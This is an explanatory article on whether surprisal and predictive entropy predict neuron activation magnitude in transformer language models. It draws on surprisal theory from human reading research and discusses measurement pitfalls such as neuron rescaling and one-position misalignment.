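# Do surprisal and entropy predict how strongly neurons in a language model activate?

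## What surprisal, entropy and neuron activations are

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Surprisal and entropy are both calculated from these probabilities. Surprisal measures how unlikely the token that actually came next was, while entropy measures how uncertain the model was beforehand. The model also contains neurons, tens of thousands of them even in a small model, and each neuron produces a number called its activation on every token. Whether surprisal and entropy predict the size of those activations is an empirical question. Neurons might activate more strongly on tokens the model rated improbable, or more weakly, or there might be little relationship.

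### From a token to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the usual way of describing how information moves through one comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). When GPT-2 Small, an early open model from OpenAI, processes the text "She poured the milk into her", it first replaces each token with its embedding, a learned list of 768 numbers. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer can remove something from the vector only by adding its negative.

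The layers are grouped into blocks (GPT-2 Small has twelve). Each block has an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), also called a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions. For example, it can pass to the token "her" the information that "milk" appeared two tokens earlier. The MLP contains the neurons and processes each position separately.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, set out the steps after the last block. A final normalization subtracts the vector's mean from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, which brings every vector to a common scale before a learned rescaling. The unembedding, a large matrix, then turns the 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Last comes the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of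 each logit $z_i$ and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model computes a probability distribution and neuron activations at every position, so a text of a thousand tokens yields a thousand distributions and, for each neuron, a thousand activations. A test of whether surprisal and entropy predict activation strength starts from these two sets of numbers.

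### A neuron and its activation

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. In the plain MLP of GPT-2 it has an input weight vector $w_{in}$, a bias $b$ and an output weight vector $w_{out}$. The model takes the normalized residual stream $x$, multiplies it with the input weights, adds the bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, typically one called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero:

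$$a = \sigma(w_{in} \cdot x + b)$$

The number $a$ is the activation. The neuron adds $a \cdot w_{out}$ to the residual stream, and the layer's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons, plus a constant. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer typically has four neurons for each dimension of the residual stream. At that ratio, GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer and about 37,000 in total.

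Most newer models have a gated MLP instead. The commonest kind is SwiGLU, according to Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, who name the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral models as examples. A gated neuron has two input vectors where the plain one has one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write its activation, leaving out biases, as

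$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x) \cdot (w_{in} \cdot x)$$

where Swish is a smooth function much like GELU. The gate decides roughly whether the neuron is on, and the second factor sets how far it goes and in which direction. With a gate value of 3, Swish gives about 2.86. If the second factor is 2, the activation is about 5.7; if it is −2, the activation is about −5.7. In the first case the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream and in the second it subtracts it, equally hard. A plain GELU neuron can hardly do this, because GELU never falls below about −0.17.

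Here, "strongly" refers to activation magnitude, the absolute value of a neuron's activation on one token. Averaging the gated neuron's signed activations over the two tokens would give zero, which could wrongly suggest that the neuron had been idle.

There are reasons to study single neurons, even though many interpretability researchers (people who try to work out how models compute what they compute) think the meaningful units are patterns spread over many neurons. The architecture treats neurons as separate items, because the nonlinearity acts on each one individually. The residual stream has no such natural axes, because rotating it, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, as Elhage and colleagues point out. There is also some experimental support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues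 (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that could carry subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B while every other unit of the same kind stayed fixed at its average value. The sets of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than the sets of coordinates of the MLP's output, and with a better method for picking the units, about 200 neurons were enough to carry nearly all of the agreement. Agreement in template sentences is a narrow task, but the result makes the single neuron a reasonable place to start.

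### Surprisal and predictive entropy

Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The surprisal of that token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

$$s_t = -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. Many papers use the natural logarithm, whose unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits. As *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) notes, a word's surprisal is also exactly what that word contributes to the loss, the error score that training reduces. Surprisal is therefore not independent of the neurons, because training adjusted every weight in the model, including theirs, to make surprisal small on average.

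Predictive entropy is the average surprisal that the model's own probabilities imply, taken over every token $v$ in the vocabulary that could come next:

$$H_{t+1} = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{\le t}) \log_2 p(v \mid x_{\le t})$$

The formula for entropy comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) use the same quantity in their study of human reading, *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, and call it "contextual entropy". Entropy is zero only when one token has all the probability. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of the number of tokens.

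Suppose that after "She poured the milk into her" a model with a tiny vocabulary allows four continuations.

| Next token | Probability | Surprisal if it comes (bits) | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| tea | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| bowl | 0.125 | 3 | 0.375 |
| glass | 0.125 | 3 | 0.375 |

The last column adds up to the entropy, 1.75 bits. Shannon used the same four probabilities to show what this number means in practice. If the four options are encoded as 0, 10, 110 and 111, the length of each codeword equals its option's surprisal, and a long message uses an average of 1.75 binary digits per symbol. Four equally likely options would need 2 binary digits per symbol.

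The entropy here is 1.75 bits whichever word turns up, while the surprisal depends on the word. Surprisal can be high even when entropy is low, which happens when the model makes a confident prediction that turns out to be wrong. If the model had given "coffee" a probability of 0.97 and the other three words 0.01 each, the entropy would be only about 0.24 bits, but the surprisal of "tea" would be 6.6 bits. Over many tokens, though, surprisal and entropy tend to rise and fall together. When a model samples text from its own unaltered probabilities, the average surprisal at a given point equals the entropy there by definition. On text written by people, how closely they match depends on how well the model's probabilities fit the text.

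The surprisal of "tea" depends on the prediction the model made one position earlier, at "her", while the activations at "tea" help produce the next prediction, a distribution over whatever follows "tea". *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) therefore distinguishes three quantities at each position: the surprisal of the incoming token (the token the model is reading there), the entropy of the distribution that token came from, and the entropy of the prediction the model is now making. The incoming token's surprisal is already fixed when a neuron activates, whereas the entropy of the new prediction is partly a result of that activation.

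The model does not receive a token's surprisal as an input. If a neuron's activation magnitude tracks surprisal, earlier layers may have computed something like it from the token's embedding and the information that attention carried over from earlier tokens. Otherwise, the neuron tracks something else that tends to accompany surprisal, such as the token's rarity.

### The question, and two others that look like it

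One can run a model over a large sample of text and record, for each token, the activation magnitude, the incoming token's surprisal and the predictive entropy. One can then check whether the magnitude tends to rise, fall or do neither as surprisal or entropy increases.

The relationship can be measured for a single neuron, a layer (for example, by averaging the magnitudes of its neurons) or the whole network, and the results may differ. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first has a magnitude of 4 on predictable tokens and 1 on improbable ones, and the second has a magnitude of 1 on predictable tokens and 4 on improbable ones. Each neuron's magnitude changes with surprisal, but in opposite directions, so the layer's average is always 2.5. A flat layer average is therefore weak evidence about individual neurons, and a rising average may come from only a few of them.

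Whether surprisal can be decoded from the activations is a separate question from whether it predicts how strongly neurons activate. Decoding means finding a rule that recovers surprisal from the whole vector of activations at a position. G. and Lindsey, for instance, grouped a model's hidden vectors by the surprisal of the incoming token and found that the group averages lay in order along a curve, so those vectors contain information about surprisal. But a vector can carry information without getting larger. If a gated neuron has an activation of +3 on predictable tokens and −3 on improbable ones, its sign fully reveals whether surprisal is low or high, but its magnitude is always 3. A decoder can also combine weak signals from thousands of neurons, none of which would show a noticeable correlation alone. If magnitudes do track surprisal, however, some decoder will succeed, since it can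 take absolute values.

The other confusion is between surprisal and words about surprise. Researchers often read neurons as detectors of concepts. Gerstner and Schütze offer this reading as an aid to intuition, though their method does not depend on it. On that reading, there could well be a neuron that activates on "astonished", "unexpectedly" and "shock" but has no particular connection to surprisal. The word "surprise" is highly predictable after "much to my", so its surprisal is low even though the concept is present. In "she poured the milk into her carburettor", the last word has very high surprisal, although nothing in the sentence mentions surprise.

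### Why the relationship would be useful

Surprisal and entropy are easy to calculate from the probabilities a model already computes, whereas recording and interpreting tens of thousands of activations per token is slow. If surprisal and entropy tracked activations, a researcher could use them to find the places in a text where a model does something unusual and look there first. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes surprisal as a window into a model's representations, on the hypothesis that those representations make some tokens more surprising to the model than others. Something inside the model clearly produces the probabilities, but it may not show up as larger or smaller activations.

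The other motive is to make models faster. Many of a language model's hidden values are at or near zero, and which ones depends on the input. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) calls this activation sparsity. A neuron close to zero adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so a model could skip it. Liu and colleagues tested the ideal case, in which every magnitude is known in advance and the smallest 70 per cent in each layer are dropped. For most of their models, perplexity (the exponential of average surprisal) rose by less than 3 per cent. In practice, finding the magnitudes takes most of the computation that skipping is meant to save, so a predictor that needs little computation would be valuable. *Sparse Brains are Also Adaptive Brains* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses surprisal and entropy for this purpose, adjusting the threshold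 below which neurons are skipped.

Even a strong correlation would have limits as a guide to skipping neurons. Surprisal is a single number per token, so by itself it could indicate how many neurons to keep for that token, but choosing which ones would require knowing how each neuron relates to surprisal. At a given position, only the incoming token's surprisal is available in time to guide skipping, because the predictive entropy can't be computed until the last layer has finished.

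## Where the measures come from: research on human reading

Psycholinguists, who study how people understand language, used surprisal to predict human behavior long before anyone compared it with neuron activations in language models. According to surprisal theory, the effort of reading a word grows linearly with the word's surprisal. Researchers can't observe effort directly, so to test the theory they also need a linking hypothesis, an assumption that connects the computed quantity to something measurable, such as reading time. Predicting activation strength from surprisal requires a linking hypothesis too, and this older research is the obvious place to borrow one.

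### Surprisal as the cost of changing one's mind

The theory goes back to Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*. One of his examples was the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell". Most readers take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell", because the sentence is about a horse that somebody raced past the barn. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence. Hale used a parser that keeps every grammatical analysis of the words so far and gives each one a probability. A new word rules out the analyses it doesn't fit, and Hale proposed that this ruling out is the work a reader does. If $\alpha_i$ is the total probability of all analyses compatible with the first $i$ words, the load at word $i$ is

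$$\log_2 \frac{\alpha_{i-1}}{\alpha_i} = -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

which is the word's surprisal. With a small grammar whose main probabilities came from a sample of parsed text, no word before "fell" had a surprisal above 1 bit, and "fell" had 5.9.

Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, a manuscript that the journal *Cognition* published in 2008, reached the same formula from a more general starting point. Suppose a reader has beliefs about which complete sentence, with which structure, is under way. Call each candidate $T$ and its probability before the next word $P_{old}(T)$. When the word $w$ arrives, every candidate without $w$ in that place drops to zero. The others have to sum to one again, so each is divided by $p(w)$, the probability the word had in its context. Levy measured the size of this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard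 measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D(P_{new} \,\|\, P_{old}) = \sum_T P_{new}(T) \log \frac{P_{new}(T)}{P_{old}(T)} = \sum_T P_{new}(T) \log \frac{1}{p(w)} = -\log p(w)$$

The ratio inside the logarithm is the same for every surviving candidate, so it can be factored out of the sum, and the remaining probabilities add up to one. If "fell" had a probability of 1/64, each surviving candidate becomes 64 times as probable and the update is 6 bits, regardless of how many candidates survive or what their grammar is. The size of the update equals the word's surprisal exactly only if the reader tracks every candidate and nothing outside the sentence changes at the same time. For a reader who tracks only a few likely analyses, the two are approximately equal.

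Levy concluded that a reader's mental grammar can affect the difficulty of a word only through the probability it gives that word, which he called a causal bottleneck. Different grammars that give the same probabilities therefore predict the same difficulties, and the only number left to estimate is how much difficulty each bit of surprisal causes.

None of this explains why a bigger update to the probabilities should take more work, and a reviewer pointed out that it need not. Levy replied in a footnote that he found it plausible that activation levels in the brain represent the probabilities, that larger differences in activation correspond to larger physical differences, and that larger physical changes use more resources. His reply is probably the closest precursor to the idea that surprisal predicts how strongly neurons in a language model activate.

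Levy's assumption is a fairly loose precedent for this question, though. Levy called it plausible but did not test it, and it concerns the *change* in activation from one word to the next, whereas activation magnitude is the level on a single token. Suppose two groups of brain cells represent the two readings of the horse sentence, and their activations go from 0.98 and 0.02 before "fell" to 0 and 1 after it. The change is large, but the total is 1 both times. A researcher who measured only total activation would find no effect of surprisal, even if the system worked exactly as Levy imagined.

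### The test on readers

Researchers can't observe a reader's own probabilities directly, so they have traditionally estimated them with the cloze task, in which people complete a sentence fragment and the researcher counts how many give each word. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, explain why this works badly for surprisal. Surprisal theory depends on ratios between probabilities, so the step from 0.0001 to 0.0099 matters as much as the step from 0.01 to 0.99, but measuring the first step would take an impractical number of participants. Researchers therefore take the probabilities from a language model and hope that they are close to the reader's.

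The usual test compares two regressions. Long words and rare words take longer to read, and they also tend to have high surprisal, so a raw correlation between surprisal and reading time could come entirely from length and frequency. The baseline regression predicts reading time from those two properties. A second regression adds surprisal. The researcher fits both on part of the data and checks which one gives higher probability to reading times it has not seen. The gain in fit, averaged over $N$ words, is

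$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \left[ \log f_{\text{with surprisal}}(y_t) - \log f_{\text{baseline}}(y_t) \right]$$

where $y_t$ is the reading time of word $t$ and $f$ is the probability density the regression gives to it. A $\Delta$ above zero means that surprisal helps to predict reading times beyond what length and frequency already explain.

Wilcox and colleagues ran this test in eleven languages from five families. Between 29 and 54 native speakers of each language had read the same twelve encyclopedia-style articles while a camera tracked their eyes. The main measure was gaze duration, the total time the eyes rest on a word the first time they reach it. Earlier words can also slow the reading of a word (spillover), so the regressions included the properties of the two previous words. With surprisal from mGPT, a multilingual model, the gain was significantly above zero in all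 eleven languages.

The gains were small, between 0.012 and 0.040 per word. If the logarithms are natural, the probability density assigned to a typical reading time rose by only 1 to 4 per cent. Most of the variation in gaze duration is unrelated to surprisal. Still, the slope was similar in every language, at 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit of surprisal. Readers would look at a word with a probability of one in a thousand (about 10 bits) for 20 to 40 milliseconds longer than at a perfectly predictable word of the same length and frequency. The previous word's surprisal added at most 2 milliseconds per bit.

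Wilcox and colleagues also fitted curves relating surprisal to reading time. The curves were no better than straight lines for any language or model they tried. This supports a linear relationship, but not very strongly, because the texts had only about 1,500 to 3,000 words per language, so a slight bend would be hard to detect. Other groups have recently argued for curves that bend upwards or downwards.

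### Entropy and anticipation

Surprisal describes a response, because the reader has to see the word first. Readers may also prepare. Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times*, proposed that people set aside time for a word according to how hard they expect it to be, and they measured that expectation with contextual entropy, the entropy of the distribution the word came from. (Some earlier studies used the entropy of the *following* word instead.)

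Entropy has a weaker effect on reading times than surprisal. When Wilcox and colleagues replaced surprisal with entropy, the fit usually got worse. When they kept surprisal and added entropy, the fit for gaze duration improved in eight of the eleven languages with mGPT, but the improvement was significant in only three (English, Greek and Turkish). With all the languages pooled, the improvement was clear. Pimentel and colleagues also found that surprisal captures spillover onto later words, while entropy generally doesn't.

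Entropy does better at predicting what readers do before they have properly looked at a word. *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (Haller, Bolliger and Jaeger, 2024) cites a finding by Pimentel and colleagues that entropy could predict whether readers skip a word as well as surprisal does. In Haller and colleagues' own eye-tracking data from 61 German readers, surprisal predicted reading times better than entropy for all five models they tried, and adding entropy to surprisal helped only with the two GPT-2 models. People with higher scores on cognitive tests generally showed smaller effects of both measures. Averaging over readers hides such differences, just as averaging over a layer can hide differences between neurons.

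### Brain responses

Reading time gives one number per word, but electrodes on the scalp record how the response to a word changes over time. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the voltage dips. This dip, called the N400, is usually deeper for less predictable words. A workshop paper, *The more human-like the language model...* (2022), uses 43 transformer models to compare surprisal with raw probability as predictors of the N400. The two measures differ most among improbable words. A fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 is a change of less than 0.01, but it raises surprisal by 6.6 bits. Surprisal was the better predictor for the two models that fitted the N400 best, OPT-6.7B and GPT-J, and its advantage was greater the better a model fitted. So the N400 seems to follow the logarithm of probability more closely than probability itself.

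It is less certain that the N400 reflects predictability. Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, reanalyzed three German experiments that separated how expected a word is from how closely it is associated with its context. In one of them, John entered or left a restaurant and then "opened the menu". The menu is unexpected once he has left, but it is still associated with restaurants. The N400 was about the same in both cases. It was larger only when John had entered an apartment, where the menu is neither expected nor associated. A later response, the P600, was larger in both cases where the menu was unexpected, once the researchers had corrected for its overlap with the N400. If surprisal measured only expectancy, it should therefore match the P600.

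Surprisal from three German language models matched neither response consistently. Krieger and colleagues concluded that simple association distorts surprisal, particularly in the smaller models, by giving a word a higher probability than it should have when related words came earlier. A researcher who uses surprisal to measure how unexpected a token was may therefore partly be measuring how well the token fits the topic. The same problem arises when surprisal is used to predict a network's activations instead of brain responses, since some neurons may well respond to topic.

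The same study shows how significance tests can mislead. In the third experiment, the target word had already appeared in the text in every condition, and the N400 did not differ between conditions. Surprisal from two of the three models still significantly improved the regression in the N400 time window, although the improvement was close to zero. Elsewhere in the study, surprisal was a significant predictor but predicted the wrong pattern across conditions. With many thousands of measurements, a tiny effect is enough for significance, and a researcher recording a language model's activations can easily have millions.

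Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures slow changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) used surprisal from 17 models in three families to predict activity in the brain's language areas. One dataset came from 78 people listening to stories, the other from a small group reading short passages. In both, the fit got significantly worse as models grew, although the trend in the second dataset was no longer significant when Lin and Schuler averaged over participants. Surprisal from larger models also predicts reading times less well, apparently because these models become better than people at predicting rare words. Lin and Schuler note that larger models did better in studies that predicted brain activity from a model's internal vectors, so a model's surprisal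 and its internal state are not interchangeable, even as predictors of the same kind of brain data.

### When surprisal predicts too little

The theory began with garden-path sentences, but they have proved the hardest for it to explain. Surprisal from ordinary language models rises at words like "fell", but far too little to match how much readers slow down. When Yoshida and colleagues converted GPT-2 Small's surprisal into milliseconds, it accounted for only 7, 19 and 15 per cent of the human slowdown in three kinds of garden-path sentence, measured one word after the ambiguity is resolved. Several researchers had concluded from similar failures that readers must do extra work that surprisal leaves out, such as rebuilding the sentence.

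The alternative is that the theory is right and GPT-2's probabilities are wrong. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the model (training it further) so that its surprisal matched human reading times on garden-path sentences. On sentences it had not seen, the fine-tuned model accounted for 73, 83 and 73 per cent of the slowdown. It also predicted reading times on ordinary text better than before, though it became worse at predicting the text itself. Many researchers attribute the slowdown at the verb in "the reporter that the senator attacked" to memory, and there the best fine-tuned model accounted for only 22 per cent of it.

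This rescues surprisal theory but may make it hard to refute. The theory says that *some* probability distribution predicts reading effort, and researchers could keep retraining a model until they find one. Yoshida and colleagues raise this problem themselves and suggest limiting which training methods and data are acceptable.

### From readers to networks

In all these studies, the surprisal came from a language model and the response came from a person. Neither system received signals from the other, so any agreement between them needs explaining, and the natural explanation is that both have learned the statistics of the same language. Even this explanation calls for care, because *Computational Models to Study Language Processing in the Human Brain* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a warning by Guest and Martin that a model can predict neural activity without representing the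 neural system.

A correlation between surprisal and a neuron's activation in the same language model is much less remarkable than one between surprisal and human reading times, because the same weights and text determine both the incoming token's surprisal and the activation. The correlation will rarely be exactly zero, even if no part of the network represents surprisal, so a nonzero result is not very informative. The correlation's size and sign are more informative, and so is whatever remains of it after controls like the length and frequency terms in the reading studies.

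The idea of effort does not carry over well to language models either. A reader can linger on a difficult word, but a standard transformer performs the same number of multiplications for a predictable token as for an improbable one in the same position, and an activation of 5 takes no longer to compute than one of 0.5. The last step of Levy's footnote, from bigger physical changes to greater use of resources, therefore has no clear counterpart in a transformer. According to surprisal theory, improbable words take more time to read, but without that step the theory gives no reason to expect a neuron to be more active on improbable tokens rather than less.

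Levy's equation holds for a language model, because the model's next-token probabilities, multiplied together, define a distribution over whole texts. But much of the update may concern only the token just read. After "The prize went to Maria", a rare surname could easily have a surprisal of 12 bits while the model's predictions for the rest of the sentence stay almost the same. In general, surprisal is only an upper limit on how much predictions about the *following* text change, because seeing a token of probability $p$ can multiply the probability of any continuation by at most $1/p$.

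The causal bottleneck in Levy's account also fails for neurons. In that account, representations affect difficulty only through surprisal, so equally probable words should take equally long to read. A neuron's activation, however, is part of the representation. Doubling the $w_{in}$ of a gated neuron and halving its $w_{out}$ doubles every activation of that neuron but doesn't change what it adds to the residual stream, so all the model's probabilities stay the same. Surprisal therefore cannot determine the level of an activation as Levy's account says it determines the difficulty of a word.

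When surprisal predicts human behavior badly, the theory may still be right, because the model's probabilities may differ from the reader's. The results with the fine-tuned GPT-2 show that this can happen. A network is easier to test in this respect, because we can use its own probabilities and record its activations almost without noise. If surprisal still predicts activation magnitude poorly, the problem is in the linking hypothesis or the choice of measure rather than in the probability estimates.

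## Choosing the activation measure and matching it to the right token

"How strongly neurons activate" can refer to at least eight different measurements, and papers sometimes give them confusingly similar names. For example, *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) uses "token activation strength" for the length (norm) of a 768-number hidden vector at layer 8, which measures the residual stream rather than any neuron. The table lists the main options. Its last column deals with a problem of units, since some measures change when a neuron is rescaled even if the model's predictions stay the same.

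| Measure | What it captures | Effect of rescaling neurons on a correlation with surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Signed activation of one neuron | How far the neuron goes, and in which direction | Same size, but the sign can flip |
| Activation magnitude of one neuron | How far it goes in either direction | None |
| Mean activation magnitude of a layer | The typical size of the layer's activations | Can change completely |
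| Share of neurons above a threshold | How many neurons are active | Can change, unless the neurons are ReLUs and the threshold is zero |
| Write norm of one neuron | The size of what the neuron adds to the residual stream | None |
| Layer output norm | The size of what all the layer's neurons add together | None |
| Residual-stream norm | The size of the running total, including the embedding and attention | None |
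| Similarity of activation patterns | Whether the same neurons are active on two tokens | Can change for activations, none for layer outputs |

Each neuron adds a vector to the layer's output, so the layer output norm depends on the directions of those vectors as well as their write norms. Two neurons with write norms of 3 produce an output of length 6 if their vectors point the same way, about 4.2 if the vectors are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposite. Many neurons can therefore have large activations on a token while the layer adds very little.

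Another measure is the number of active neurons. In *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), fewer neurons were active on more predictable input in a model with 65,536 neurons. This result links surprisal to activation, but the model was not a standard transformer, and the task was artificial, with letters as tokens. A count also doesn't show whether the neurons that stayed active had larger or smaller activations.

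Measures of similarity or distance come closest to Levy's footnote, which concerned the change in activation from one word to the next. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) includes the distance between the final-layer vectors at neighboring positions among its thirteen signals per token. The parallel with Levy is loose because a reader's brain moves from one state to the next, whereas a transformer starts the vector at each position from that token's own embedding. Two neighboring vectors may therefore be far apart simply because the tokens are different.

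### Raw activations have no fixed unit

The simplest case is a neuron with a ReLU, a nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For any positive number $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

Suppose the neuron has an activation of 2 on some token and an output vector of length 3, so its write norm is 6. If we multiply its input weights and bias by 10 and divide its output weights by 10, the activation becomes 20 and the output vector's length becomes 0.3, but the write norm is still 6. The rest of the network receives the same vector, so its predictions don't change. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that each hidden unit can have its own positive scaling factor.

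The earlier example doubled a gated neuron's $w_{in}$ (its up-projection weights) and halved its $w_{out}$. Any positive factor preserves the neuron's contribution in this way if the gate is unchanged, as Kim (2026) shows in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. The gate can't be rescaled this way because multiplying the input of Swish by a number doesn't multiply its output by the same number (*Dead-Direction Conditioners*, 2026). *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states the rule for any nonzero factor per neuron, so the factor can also be negative. With a factor of −1, an activation of +5 becomes −5 and the output vector reverses. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is therefore meaningful only together with the neuron's output vector.

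GPT-2 is a partial exception, because GELU isn't exactly proportional. For an input of 1, GELU gives 0.84, but multiplying the input by 10 and dividing the result by 10 gives 1, so the rescaled network would make slightly different predictions. GELU fixes the scale of GPT-2's activations in this sense, but the neurons' output vectors can still differ in length, so two neurons with equal activations may add very different amounts to the residual stream.

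Kim notes that rescaling also happens in practice, when some methods of quantization (storing a model's numbers with fewer bits) first move scale from the activations into neighboring weights. Kim's experiments concern gradients, which measure how sensitive the error is to each weight, but they show that an arbitrary unit can be badly misleading. Rescaling a sentiment classifier did not affect its predictions but changed how its attention heads ranked by gradient size. After Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads, accuracy was 95 per cent under one scaling and 51 per cent under the other.

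Multiplying all of one neuron's magnitudes by 10 does not change a correlation within that neuron, because their proportions stay the same, but it can change the pattern in an average over neurons. In the earlier example of a two-neuron layer, one neuron has a magnitude of 4 on predictable tokens and 1 on improbable ones, and the other has the reverse, so the average is 2.5 on both kinds of token. If the first neuron's magnitudes are multiplied by 10, the average becomes 20.5 on predictable tokens and 7 on improbable ones.

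| Version of the same model | Average on predictable tokens | Average on improbable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Neuron that prefers improbable tokens, rescaled by 10 | 7 | 20.5 |
| Neuron that prefers predictable tokens, rescaled by 10 | 20.5 | 7 |

All three versions make identical predictions, but as surprisal rises, the layer average stays flat in one, rises in another and falls in the third. A published layer average of raw magnitudes is therefore hard to interpret, whatever its correlation with surprisal.

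Averaging write norms instead solves this problem, because rescaling a neuron to make its activations larger makes its output vector smaller by the same factor. Dividing each neuron's magnitudes by their standard deviation before averaging also removes the differences in scale, but then a neuron that adds almost nothing counts as much as one that adds a lot.

The write norm doesn't account for the length of the residual-stream vector. A layer normalizes the residual stream before reading it, so a contribution of length 6 matters much more in a vector of length 60 than in one of length 600. Dividing the write norm by the residual-stream norm at the same position adjusts for this, but the ratio still doesn't show whether later layers use the direction the neuron wrote to.

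### Which surprisal, and which entropy

Several surprisals and entropies can be computed at any one position, so choosing among them needs as much care as choosing the activation measure. G. and Lindsey distinguish most of the quantities in the next table in an appendix. The table also includes the next token's surprisal, which is not on their list.

| Quantity | Symbol | When its value is settled | Relation to the activations at position $t$ |
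|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token's surprisal | $s_{t-1}$ | When token $t-1$ arrives | The activations may retain it |
| Entropy of the distribution the incoming token came from | $H_t$ | After the last layer at $t-1$ | It may influence the activations |
| Incoming token's surprisal | $s_t$ | When token $t$ arrives | It may influence the activations |
| Entropy of the next prediction | $H_{t+1}$ | After the last layer at $t$ | The model computes it from the activations |
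| Next token's surprisal | $s_{t+1}$ | When token $t+1$ arrives | It depends on the activations and on a token the model has not yet seen |
| Entropy one prediction later | $H_{t+2}$ | After the last layer at $t+1$ | The same, plus the activations at $t+1$ |

A neuron's activation can correlate with $s_{t+1}$ only because the neuron is active in contexts where the model tends to predict badly. The neuron can't be responding to the surprisal itself, because token $t+1$ is still to come.

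Even the incoming token's surprisal is only partly available to the neurons. The model completes its prediction for token $t$ in the last layer at position $t-1$, and a standard transformer doesn't feed that prediction back into its lower layers. For example, attention in the third block at position $t$ can read only what the embedding and the first two blocks contributed at $t-1$. A neuron in an early layer can therefore use at most a cruder, unfinished version of the prediction.

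Surprisal values and activations are easy to misalign by one position. Software usually calculates surprisal by comparing the prediction at each position with the token that follows, so the first number in the list is the surprisal of the second token. Matching the two lists entry by entry therefore pairs the activations at $t$ with $s_{t+1}$, and the researcher has to shift the surprisal list by one place to get $s_t$. Published formulas don't always show which pairing the researchers used. Torrielli and colleagues write $p_t$ for the distribution over the *next* token and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and then define surprisal as $-\log p_t(x_t)$. Taken literally, this scores a token with the prediction for the token after it. That is probably loose notation, but someone repeating the analysis would have to check the code.

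Correct alignment doesn't make these quantities independent. G. and Lindsey took a fixed context whose next-token distribution had entropy $H$, appended one token from a chosen rank in that distribution, and measured the entropy $H'$ of the following prediction. If $s$ is the appended token's surprisal, the results fitted a straight line approximately:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{s - H}{H} + \beta$$

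The difference $s - H$ is the excess surprisal, the amount by which a token was more surprising than the model expected. Tokens with high excess surprisal tended to leave the model less certain about what came next. A neuron that only tracks the incoming token's surprisal will therefore often correlate with the next prediction's entropy as well, and the reverse is also true. (G. and Lindsey also changed the activations directly, to test whether the model's representation of surprisal influences its entropy.)

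The slope $a$ was similar for chats and web text, but $\beta$ was near zero on web text and strongly negative in the chat format. In a chat, entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Pooling chats with web pages would therefore mix two different relationships.

### When a few tokens dominate the result

A few tokens in a text can have extremely large values, known as massive activations, in a handful of fixed dimensions of the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports them in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B, on tokens that include the first one and a period or line break. In some other models, words such as "and" and "of" have them too. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes these values as important bias terms that stay nearly constant through most of the middle layers.

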